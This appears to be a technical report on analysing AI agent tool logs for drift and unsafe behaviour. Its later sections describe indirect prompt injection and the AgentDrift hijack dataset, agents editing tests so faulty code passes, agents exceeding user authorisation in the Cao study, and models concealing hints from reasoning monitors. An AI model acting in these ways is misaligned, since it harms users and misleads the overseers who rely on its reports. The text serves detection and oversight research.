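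Gradual drift needs an extra step, because a detector for sudden changes may report its start and end as two separate drifts. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) compares how often different kinds of run occur before, between and after two such drifts. It uses a chi-square test to decide whether the two drifts are the start and end of one gradual change. During a staged rollout, for example, the runs in the middle period should look like a mixture of those before and after it.

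### How large a window should be

A short window reacts quickly but contains little evidence, while a long one may mix old and new behaviour. Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, adapt a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The "species" can be activities, transitions or whole traces. Let f₁ be the number of species seen exactly once, f₂ the number seen exactly twice, and n the number of observations. Then

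estimated number of species = species seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (1 − 2f₂ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂))

Coverage estimates the probability that the next transition will be of a kind already seen. The example log contains 49 transitions of seven kinds. Only one kind (edit to submit) occurs once and only one (test to edit) occurs twice, so f₁ and f₂ are both 1. The estimated number of kinds is 7.5, and the coverage is 1 − (1/49) × (1 − 2/50), or 0.98.

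The method closes a window when the window's coverage passes a threshold, which it adjusts as further events bring smaller gains. Imenkamp and colleagues tested it on a log of hospital patients with sepsis by discovering a process model from each window. The models' average F1, which combines fitness and precision, was 0.76, compared with 0.61 for fixed windows of 20 events and 0.62 for windows that began with each patient's registration. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because it uses the best of three definitions of a species and only one fixed window size.

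These windows are far too small for detecting changes in frequency. In a simulated gradual drift, they grew from an average of 9.3 events to 13.3, which is about the length of one trace. The ten-run example has 98% coverage of transitions but can't distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 40%. Coverage is useful for checking that a reference window includes most kinds of behaviour, but the number of runs should depend on the smallest change in frequency the analyst wants to detect.

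### Testing many transitions

An analyst who tests every transition will probably find a difference even if nothing has changed. For the 51 transitions that Cho and colleagues counted in the SWE-agent data, tests at the 5% level would produce 2.6 false findings on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 93%. Repeating one test on new data every week for a year carries about the same risk.

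The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold here from 0.05 to about 0.001. The change from 10 to 40 untested runs in 100 is still clearly significant, but the change from 3 to 12 in 30 no longer is. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size, each window now needs about 75 runs instead of 40. A less strict alternative, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among the transitions it flags.

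It is usually better to choose a few important measures in advance and test those at a reasonable threshold. The analyst can still search the other transitions for surprises, then check any finding on later runs not used in the search.

### A case from real tool logs

In April 2026 a developer published an unusually large analysis of drift in one user's tool logs. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, used Claude to analyse 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions. (InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo.) The main measure was the number of file reads per edit:

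| Week beginning | Reads per edit |
|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 |
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 23 February | 3.2 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 9 March | 2.2 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 23 March | 2.0 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

The share of edits made to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6.2% in the first two weeks to 33.7% in mid-March. Calculating this share requires only the tool names and file paths.

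The cause is much less clear. The audit attributed the decline to reduced reasoning and linked it to a setting that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this setting changed only the interface. Anthropic later confirmed the three changes described above, but reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 to 2.8 before the first of them, so they can explain only the later part of the decline. Another possible cause is "adaptive thinking", which Cherny said a new model had introduced in early February (Fortune, 2026).

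The developer's work also changed. In February they ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in early March they ran five to ten or more across ten projects. The reference period was also unstable, with the ratio falling by three-quarters, and it contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the mid-March period. The logs are good evidence of drift, but they aren't enough to determine how much of it came from the agent.

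### Why the process map may not change

Cho and colleagues built one automaton from customer-service runs by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini on the same tasks. The automaton replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000, but this result is less impressive because the training data included runs by every model.

A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Average fitness was 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the automaton more than the language model does, and that the models differ mainly in how often they take each transition. This seems plausible for customer service, although the regular message format probably accounts for some of the similarity.

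A model swap can therefore change how often an agent takes a shortcut without adding anything to the map. Suppose ten of the 100 runs in the reference window go from edit to submit without running the tests, so the automaton includes an arrow from edit to submit. If a new model skips the tests in 40 of 100 runs, every run still follows existing arrows, and fitness is 1.000 in both windows. More broken code may reach users even though the two maps are identical.

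This limits drift detectors that rely on conformance. *Gradual Drift Detection in Process Models Using Conformance Metrics* (2022) tracks fitness and precision in a sliding window, a method that outperformed earlier ones on 120 synthetic logs. Such a detector can react to new or missing transitions, but it may barely respond when an existing shortcut becomes four times as common. For a model swap, comparing transition frequencies is more informative.

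### A tool that changes during a session

Drift can also begin in the middle of a run. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted a psychological test in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning. The agents had three groups of five interchangeable scheduling tools, and only one group worked at a time. The working group changed silently after turn 15. After turns 40 and 65, Ye copied each session and continued it in three ways: the working group changed back to an earlier one, switched to another, or stayed the same.

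The table shows results after turn 40 in two cases, one where nothing changed and one where the third group, which had never worked before, became the working one. Each model had 16 runs. A turn counted as completed if the agent called at least one working tool, along with any supporting tools the task needed, and avoided forbidden actions.

| Model | Calls to working group: no change | Calls to working group: new group | Turns completed: no change | Turns completed: new group |
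|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% | 17% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 40% | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 23% | 80% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 25% | 98% | 87% |

GPT-5.5 completed most turns because it called several groups at once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to stay with the group it chose early, so some of its runs used the working tools almost all the time and others almost never. An average across such runs can hide this split.

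Ye also tried a prompt that told the agents to reuse the last successful tool and to switch groups after a failure. To calculate the score, Ye took the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplied these shares together. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.86 instead of 0.14, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.74 instead of 0.38, but the other two models' scores hardly changed.

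An agent that keeps calling a broken tool produces the same sequence of tool names as before, so a trace of names alone may show no drift. The log must include the outcome of each call. Analysts also need sessions without a change for comparison. Gemini left 20% of turns incomplete in those sessions, and without them an analyst might blame the change for all of its incomplete turns.

### Separating agent, task, tool and evaluator drift

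The best way to find the source of drift is to change one part of the system while keeping the others the same:

| Possible source | Test |
|---|---|
| Agent | Run the old and new versions on the same saved tasks, with the same tools and evaluator |
| Tasks | Compare the two periods separately for each type of task |
| Tools | Send the same saved arguments to the old and new versions of the tool |
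| Evaluator | Score the same saved runs again |

A change in the mix of tasks can easily look like a change in the agent. Suppose an agent skips the tests on 5% of bug fixes and 50% of documentation edits. If documentation makes up one-ninth of the tasks, 10% of all runs are untested. If documentation grows to seven-ninths, 40% are untested, although the agent behaves the same on each type of task. Task mixes do shift in practice. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months.

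*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of saved requests and a fresh set. Its drift statistic is the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering or asking a human. The new choice may be better, so a difference is not necessarily a fault.

Agents also vary from run to run without any update, so the analyst needs to know how often the same version gives different answers to the same request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which repeating a request to the same version produced a different answer 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4. If two versions give different answers to 8% of requests, and each changes its own answer on 7% when asked again, the update has probably changed very little.

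After a known model update, the old reference window no longer describes normal behaviour. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires the operator to suspend the agent, delete the baseline and build a new one before restarting. That is reasonable for a high-risk system whose alarms depend on the baseline, but the operator should also keep a copy of the old baseline to measure what the update changed.

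Looking at each alarm separately can also hide the cause. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two alarms. Under one cause, both go off or neither does, with equal probability. Under the other, exactly one goes off, and it is equally likely to be either. Each alarm goes off half the time under either cause, so only their joint pattern distinguishes the causes. An operator should therefore store the alarms for the model, tools and tasks with a common clock, not just as separate weekly totals.

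### When the evaluator changes

Many teams use a language model to judge runs or label their phases, and a change in this evaluator can look like a change in the agent. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4o as the evaluator, in which a measure of how strongly preferences were coupled averaged 1.176 across eight repetitions in May 2026. In June it was exactly zero in all eight, although the protocol and the dated version of the model were the same. The researchers conclude that a silent update to the model is the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the experiment could also produce eight exact zeros, and saved answers to a fixed set of questions would help distinguish an update from a fault.

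*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a fixed set to monitor the evaluator continuously. In the main configuration, 200 saved items have permanent human scores, and the current evaluator rescores one of these "anchors" after every fifth new item. Changes in the product can't affect the saved items, so if the gap between the evaluator's scores and the human scores shifts, the evaluator must have changed.

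One e-process, the anchor monitor, tracks this gap, and a separate set, the product monitor, tracks the product's scores. The method attributes drift to the product if only the product monitor raises an alarm, and to the evaluator if the anchor monitor also raises one, either earlier or within a fixed number of items afterwards.

Li tested the anchor monitor on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. A common alternative is to run a z-test on a rolling window after every observation, at the 5% level. When nothing changed, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams, compared with 3% of each for the anchor monitor.

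To simulate a silent update, Li replaced the evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in all 60 streams of answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries, with median delays of 498 and 555 items. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, it detected the change in just four of 60 streams on each dataset. Even with the larger set of anchors, a team that scores ten runs a day would wait about seven weeks for an alarm.

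The method never attributed the effect of this replacement to the product, partly because the new evaluator was more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the product's scores. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the evaluator as the source of the change in 110 of 120 streams of answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. Half of these streams also contained a real decline in the product. The method is not designed to report both changes, so an operator who has fixed the evaluator still needs to check the product.

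For tool logs, the anchors could be saved runs that people have judged or divided into phases. Li's experiments used short texts, so the number of anchors and the delay may differ for agent runs. Human standards can also change, so the operator should review the saved labels from time to time.

### Tool sets that grow

Darbari and colleagues point out that methods for detecting process drift assume a roughly fixed set of activities. Agent systems add, change and retire tools while in use, and some agents create new skills for themselves.

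Suppose a team adds a tool named "run_checks", which runs both the tests and a style checker. Before the change, 90 of 100 runs call "test" before submitting. Afterwards, 60 of 100 do so and another 30 call "run_checks" instead. The agent still tests its work as often as before, but if the activities are tool names, the number of apparently untested runs rises from 10 to 40, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about one in a million. Conformance checking against a process model from the reference window also counts every run that uses the new tool as a deviation, because the model contains no transitions to that tool.

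If a new tool does an old job, the analyst can keep a dated table that assigns both tools to the same activity. If the tool does something new, it needs its own activity and a new reference window. Until there are enough runs to fill that window, the analyst can report the change in the tool set separately from changes in behaviour. One possible measure is the Jaccard distance between the old and new tool sets, which is 1 minus the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. Adding one tool to a set of five gives 1 − 5/6, or 0.17.

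The analyst can also compare only the activities available in both periods, but a change to one tool can still affect how often the agent uses others. For example, a better search tool may reduce the number of file reads, even though the agent could read files in both periods.

Darbari and colleagues propose a public benchmark in which tools and roles change and the correct findings are known. It would measure, among other things, how well methods work with unfamiliar tools. It is still a proposal, and they leave open how to define a frequent pattern when activities can appear, disappear or change their meaning. A change in meaning is the hardest to notice in a log, because a tool can keep its name while its function changes. An operator who records the tool's version with every call can at least see when that happened.

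## What tool traces show and hide about unsafe behaviour

Comparing a run with earlier runs can flag a harmless one as unusual and miss a harmful one that looks exactly like a good run. Whether a log reveals unsafe behaviour depends on where the harm leaves evidence and whether the operator recorded that part of the run.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Where the evidence is | Example | What the analyst needs |
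|---|---|---|
| An unusual tool or order of tools | An agent fixing a date bug calls a tool that reads stored passwords | Tool names |
| A harmful argument to a usual tool | An agent asked to pay the rent sends the money to a stranger | Arguments, and the landlord's account number |
| The content or effects of a call | An agent edits a test so that faulty code passes it | The text of the edit, or the original tests to run again |
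| Intent or a deliberate omission | An agent notices a security flaw and leaves it out of its report | Perhaps the agent's reasoning, but there may be no evidence at all |

Calls to unusual tools are the easiest to detect. A process model built from earlier runs has no transition to the password tool, so even a trace that records only tool names is enough to flag the call.

Tool-call arguments often look harmless to someone who knows little about the user. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, give the example of a bank customer who wants to apply for a loan and check the fees. The agent looks up the customer's credit score, balance and fees, then registers "security-audit@usbank-external.com" as a beneficiary. The tool names hint at the problem, because a loan application rarely needs a new beneficiary. The address is much stronger evidence, but only to someone who knows that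 all the customer's contacts have addresses ending in "usbank.com".

A harmful run can have the same sequence of tool names as a harmless one. Suppose a function returns the wrong date and a test catches the error. The agent searches, reads, edits the test so that it expects the wrong date, runs it and submits. The trace is S-R-E-T-U, the most common one in the example log. It fits every process model built from that log and obeys the rule that the agent must test after its last edit. Its total surprise of 2.70 bits is the lowest of the runs compared earlier, and the test is recorded as passing. A file path would show that the agent edited a test, but agents also do this for good reasons. To find the problem, someone has to read the edit or run the original test on the submitted code.

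Omissions are even harder to judge from a log. A rule can catch a missing step if the procedure always requires it, but most omissions don't break such a rule. If an agent reads a file that contains a security flaw and doesn't mention it, the log contains the same read call whether the agent overlooked the flaw, thought it unimportant or hid it.

A model's internal activity may reveal some omitted tool calls that a log can't show. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained small classifiers on this activity to estimate, before each step, whether the agent needs a tool. They suggest sending a step for review if the estimate is high but the agent plans no call. This wouldn't explain why the agent skipped the call, and it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

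### A limit on every detector

Suppose an analyst knew how often every possible trace occurs among safe runs and among unsafe runs. The total variation distance between the two groups is

distance = ½ × sum over all traces of |share of unsafe runs − share of safe runs|

It is 0 if the two groups have the same mix of traces and 1 if they have no trace in common.

A detector amounts to a choice of which traces to flag. Its true-positive rate is the share of unsafe runs with those traces, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe runs with them. The gap between the two rates is largest when the detector flags exactly the traces that are more common among unsafe runs, and this largest gap equals the distance. (The factor of ½ is there because the traces that are more common among safe runs add the same amount to the sum again.) Every detector therefore satisfies

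true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

This holds whether the detector is a simple rule, a neural network or a language model that reads the trace, and it holds even if the detector makes some decisions at random.

Discarding fields from a trace can't increase the distance. A detector that reads only tool names can also run on full traces by ignoring the other fields, so the best detector for full traces must do at least as well.

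In the weakened-test example, logging one more field can make unsafe runs much easier to detect. Suppose every run, safe or unsafe, has the tool-name sequence S-R-E-T-U. The distance between the safe and unsafe names-only traces is then 0, so a detector that flags 80% of the unsafe runs also flags 80% of the safe ones. Now suppose the log also includes file paths, and all the unsafe runs edit a test file but only 20% of the safe runs do. The distance rises to 0.8, and a detector can catch every unsafe run with a false-positive rate of 20%. Also logging the text of the edits might bring the distance close to 1.

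In a less extreme case, 10% of unsafe runs use a distinctive tool that safe runs never use, and the other 90% have the same mix of traces as safe runs. Of 1,000 unsafe runs, a detector can catch the 100 that use this tool without flagging any safe runs. It can't distinguish the other 900 from safe runs, so at a false-positive rate of 5% it will catch only 5% of them, or 45 runs. Recall is therefore at most 14.5%. (The general limit gives 15% because it doesn't account for the 100 runs already caught.) To catch half of the unsafe runs, the detector would have to flag 44% of the safe ones. Its AUROC can't exceed 0.55.

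Such a detector could still be worth running, since an alert about the distinctive tool would always be correct, but the absence of an alert would be very weak evidence that the agent had behaved safely.

At any given false-positive rate, the best detector ranks traces by how much more probable they are among unsafe runs than among safe ones. Cho and colleagues show how to calculate this with their automaton, using successful and failed runs as the two groups. An analyst can do the same with safe and unsafe runs by estimating the probabilities on the arrows separately for each group, then comparing a run's surprise under the two sets. In the example log, a submission straight after an edit has a surprise of 3.09 bits. If the same step had a surprise of 1 bit among unsafe runs, it would count as 2.09 bits of evidence that a run is unsafe. This method is optimal only if each activity depends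 on just the previous one. It also needs enough known unsafe runs to estimate their probabilities, and most operators have few.

In practice nobody knows the true distance. Testing a detector on new data gives a lower bound: the distance is at least the gap between its detection and false-alarm rates, apart from sampling error. A poor result doesn't show that the distance is small, because the detector may be ignoring useful evidence. The distance can also shrink after the analyst has estimated it, since an adversary can make a harmful run resemble a normal one.

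### Runs hijacked by injected instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. AgentDrift, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain released in September 2026, is a dataset for detecting agents that follow such instructions. It contains 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, averaging 5.67 steps each. Every step is labelled benign (B), injection point (I), hijacked (H) or failed injection (F).

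The 5,536 successful attacks follow three patterns:

| Pattern | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | B-B-I-H-H-H | Every step after the injection serves the attacker |
| Partial hijack | B-I-H-B-B | The agent serves the attacker for one or two steps, then returns to the task |
| Delayed execution | B-I-B-H-B | The agent continues the task and takes one hijacked step along the way |

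The dataset also has 4,000 ordinary runs, 1,500 runs in which the agent sees an injection and refuses to follow it, and 1,500 legitimate runs that look suspicious. In one of the suspicious-looking runs, an email contains a request for the user to forward a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a deliberately simple detector to find out whether obvious clues were enough. It is a logistic regression on six features of the whole run:

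- the number of steps
- the number of recipients outside the user's known contacts and their organisations
- whether there is any such recipient
- whether the arguments include an outside web address
- the number of calls to tools with names that contain words such as "send" or "delete"
- the number of suspicious phrases, such as "per policy", from a list of 26

The detector flagged these runs in the test set:

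| Type of run | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 410 of 466 | 88.0% |
| Delayed execution | 31 of 134 | 23.1% |
| Partial hijack | 19 of 231 | 8.2% |
| Refused injection | 42 of 225 | 18.7% |
| Legitimate but suspicious-looking | 26 of 225 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | 63 of 600 | 10.5% |

The detector did not help identify partial hijacks. It flagged them slightly less often than ordinary runs, though the difference could easily be due to chance. It also flagged refused injections more often than ordinary runs, because the attacker's text is still in the log when the agent ignores it.

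Most of the detector's success seems to come from checking for outside recipients. Across the whole dataset, 53.7% of successful attacks include an outside recipient, compared with 10.0% of ordinary runs. A rule that flags every outside recipient would therefore do almost as well as the full detector, which caught 55.4% of all attacks in the test set. The two features available from a names-only trace, the number of steps and the words in the tool names, had the smallest weights in the regression. The 88.0% for full hijacks is evidence that tool-call arguments are useful, but it is very weak evidence about what can be detected from tool names.

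The ten tools that most often returned an injection all read data, while the ten most common tools in hijacked steps all changed something or sent something out. An injection plausibly follows that order, but the order alone doesn't identify one, because an agent that reads an invoice and then pays it follows the same order.

About a fifth of the attacks (20.4%) have no outside recipient, outside web address or suspicious phrase. A detector can recognise these only by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. The evidence is often in the log even when the simple detector misses it. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports that a detector trained on the full text of the steps caught 98.6% of partial hijacks, although regularities in the synthetic data may explain some of this result.

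Reading the text in traces also causes new mistakes. One language model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated all the runs, including the tools' replies, and the researchers used it to check them. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 legitimate but suspicious-looking runs, and its responses often stated that they should have been labelled malicious. The researchers checked 1,200 runs by hand, including 200 of this type, and found 99.6% of the labels correct. A newer model might do better, but an operator shouldn't assume that a language model can distinguish suspicious wording from a harmful act.

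### What carried the result on ATBench

Cho and colleagues obtained one of their best results on ATBench, a collection of 1,000 agent runs, about half of them unsafe. Their classifier reached an AUROC of 0.894 on held-out test runs and averaged 0.864 in cross-validation on the training runs. This is much better than chance, so it seems possible to tell from a run's structure whether it is unsafe.

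However, this is the same classifier that Cho and colleagues used to predict failures, so it also had message lengths, error rates and timing. They list the most important features for the two coding datasets but not for ATBench. Their other experiments on ATBench give some idea of what the sequence of activities can do by itself:

| Features | AUROC on ATBench |
|---|---|
| Number of times each activity occurs | 0.553 |
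| Length of the run and variety of activities | 0.555 |
| Groups of activities learned from labelled runs | 0.696 |
| Length and variety, plus differences between the transitions in safe and unsafe runs | 0.703 |
| Full set, including message length, error rate and timing | 0.894 |

The sequence of activities therefore carries some information, but the full set does much better. At least part of the improvement may come from the classifier, because the full set went into a gradient-boosted model and the others into simpler logistic regressions.

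If the total variation distance is *d*, no detector can have an AUROC above 1 − (1 − *d*)²/2. An AUROC of 0.894 therefore requires a distance of at least 0.54 for the fields the classifier used. The best score from activities alone, 0.703, implies a distance of at least 0.23. The true distance for activities could be larger, since a better detector might achieve a higher AUROC.

Message length is a plausible source of the extra accuracy. In AgentDrift, tool results that contain an injection average 189 characters, compared with 88 for all results, because they contain both the normal content and the attacker's instruction. ATBench is also synthetic and its risks include injections, so a classifier might recognise some unsafe runs from their long messages without detecting anything about the agent's behaviour. Length would be a weaker clue if many runs contained injections that the agent refused,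 since ATBench counts those runs as safe. Training the same gradient-boosted classifier without message length, error rate and timing would test this directly. Until then, the 0.894 shouldn't count as a result for names-only traces.

### Agents that exceed their authorisation

Agents can behave unsafely without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that go beyond what the user has authorised because the extra access seems useful. This drift happens within one run, unlike concept drift. In the paper's example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a customer. The contact record provides everything the agent needs, but the agent also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

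The researchers built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. They counted four types of violation: accessing data beyond what the task allows, using a forbidden tool, expanding the task, and continuing after the task should have ended. The study covers 13 language models and 25,207 runs. The table shows six of the models in the basic setup, where each model calls the tools directly.

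| Model | Successful runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% |

More capable models generally committed more violations. A low violation rate can mean that the agent did little, as with Llama-4-Maverick. Similarly, when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B planned first and then carried out the plan, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in runs without a violation also fell, from 94% to 23%.

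These rates don't estimate how often agents exceed their authority in normal use, because the researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs included a violation. Half of those trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may be one reason that model has the highest rate. Most of the violations seem avoidable, since at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without any. But when a person checked 20 tasks, the permitted route was feasible in only 70% of them.

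Data violations were much more common than tool violations, which are uses of forbidden tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed a data violation on 54% of tasks and a tool violation on 19%. An analyst with a list of permitted tools can find tool violations in a trace that records only tool names. Finding a data violation may require the call arguments, because the same search tool can open the user's mailbox or the manager's. The analyst also needs to know what the user authorised, since searching the manager's mailbox is fine if the manager asked for it.

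Cao and colleagues had this information because they designed the tasks. Their software counts a violation when a call's name and arguments match an entry on a prepared list. It can miss violations that nobody anticipated, and the researchers note that they may therefore underestimate the violation rate for very capable models.

A detector that learns what is normal from past runs, such as a process model, would accept violations that are common in those runs, just as it would accept any other common shortcut. Three models committed violations in more than half of their runs. If one of these models committed a violation on a task in at least one of four runs, it did so in about 83 to 86% of its runs on that task, on average.

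The timing of violations may still be useful. Data violations were most common between about 20% and 50% of the way through a run, while the use of forbidden tools peaked after 70%. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting how much context an agent can gather early in a run and checking later whether it has already finished the task.

### Searching without a definition of misbehaviour

*Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system for cases where a prepared list is no help because nobody knows what to look for. It selects behaviours that might deserve attention, and a person decides whether they are harmful. Tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout, by contrast, require the investigator to have a particular behaviour in mind.

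*Hodoscope* measures how many actions a reviewer has to examine before finding the first confirmed problem. Precision and recall are not suitable because the system doesn't predict which actions are harmful. The baseline is a random order, in which the first of *m* problem actions among *N* appears on average at position (*N* + 1)/(*m* + 1). With five harmful actions among 1,000, a reviewer would find the first after about 167 actions. A ranking that puts one of the five in the first ten would reduce that to ten or fewer.

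This measure suits an investigation, because one clear example is often enough to define a rule and search the rest of the log. It is less suitable for deciding whether an agent is safe. Finding the first problem quickly doesn't show how many other kinds of problem remain, and a reviewer who finds nothing in the first 100 actions may have stopped too early.

A reviewer who sees only S-R-E-T-U can't confirm that the edit weakened a test, wherever the run appears in the ranking. An operator looking for unknown problems should therefore keep the full calls, at least for a sample of runs, and restrict access if the calls contain sensitive data.

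### Monitors that also read the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this as well as the calls. In the loan example, the agent's reasoning mentions a security requirement to send the customer's information for verification. This suggests that the agent believed the attacker's message and was not trying to steal anything. The operator would then know to distrust the source of the fee information. (Real reasoning may be less clear, because the instructions for generating these runs required the agent to show that it believed the attacker.)

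Adding an agent's reasoning to its tool trace can't reduce the distance between safe and unsafe runs, so the best possible monitor that sees both is at least as good as the best one that sees only the trace. A particular monitor can still get worse when it is given the reasoning. If an agent weakens a test and describes the edit as "correcting an outdated expectation", a monitor that would have flagged the edit may accept the explanation.

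There is little evidence on how monitors of actions compare with monitors of reasoning for agents that use tools. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) compared the two on question-answering tasks, where the "action" is the final answer. The prompt contained a hint or an extra condition, and the monitor had to recognise whether this had influenced the answer. Suppose a model answers correctly in one of four attempts without the hint and in all four with it. The hint then accounts for at least three-quarters of the correct answers given with it. If the monitor recognises the hint's influence in half of those correct answers, it scores 0.5/0.75, or 0.67.

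The models in this study are "looped", which means that they pass each token through the same layers several times. More loops allow more computation that never appears in the written reasoning. When the prompt told a small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, to conceal the hint, doubling the loops from four to eight lowered the score of the monitor that read only the reasoning:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
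|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

On three tasks with an extra condition instead of a hint, scores for monitoring the reasoning hardly changed with more loops, while scores for monitoring actions fell significantly. Reasoning was therefore the more stable source of evidence on these tasks, but it became much less informative on others.

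Applying this comparison to tool calls would be risky, because the models are small and a final answer contains far less evidence than a sequence of calls with arguments and results. The definitions are also confusing, because the paper states that the "action-only" monitor sees the reasoning too.

The value of reasoning also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. An operator who relies on reasoning should therefore repeat the comparison after every model update, using runs with known violations. The simplest way is to score each run twice, once from the calls alone and once with the reasoning included. If the monitor catches fewer violations with the reasoning at the same false-positive rate, the reasoning is misleading it.

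## Testing a detector before relying on it

Published scores for detectors of hijacked agents usually come from tests that differ greatly from normal use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven such evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, no evaluation varied that share, and six didn't test the detector on data from a second source. Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on their own detectors and one released monitor. They used AgentDrift, the synthetic dataset of hijacked runs, and recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions during office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

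### What each detector reads

| Detector | Input |
|---|---|
| Behavioural model | Ten features, such as the number of steps, the share of calls that seem to change something, and the length of tool results |
| Combined model | The same ten features and the number of calls to each tool |
| Sequence model | The same ten features and the tool names in order |
| Step-embedding model | A numerical representation of each step's tool name, arguments and result |
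| Text model | The words and word pairs in all the steps |
| Language-model monitor | The user's request and the tool names and arguments, but no results |

The behavioural, combined and text models are logistic regressions, and the sequence model is a small recurrent neural network. The step-embedding model is a reimplementation of DriftNet, whose code wasn't available. None of them works on a names-only trace, since even the behavioural model needs the lengths of the tool results.

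The monitor is AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It flags a run if it flags any step. Abbasi and colleagues used it with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and did not train it on either benchmark.

### From AUROC to alerts

On AgentDrift, the combined model has an AUROC of 0.879. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged 80% of the hijacked training runs. On the test runs, it caught 77.1% of the hijacked ones and flagged 19.2% of the others. If 2% of an operator's runs are hijacked, these rates give the following results for 1,000 runs:

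| | Hijacked | Not hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15.4 | 188.2 |
| Not flagged | 4.6 | 791.8 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The precision of the alerts is 15.4/203.6, or 0.076, so an analyst has to read about 12 false alerts for every true one. In general, if π is the share of runs that are hijacked,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how rare hijacked runs are. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the same detector's precision is 0.004. It would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6%, one-twelfth of its actual rate, for half of its alerts to be correct at a 2% attack rate.

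| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Monitor, Llama | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Monitor, Claude | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

The sequence model is the best of the detectors that don't read the text, but three-quarters of its alerts would be false, and its recall fell well short of the intended 80%. The text model's measured precision was perfect, but the lower bound is 0.771 because the test contained only 825 runs that weren't hijacked. There are also other reasons to distrust the perfect score.

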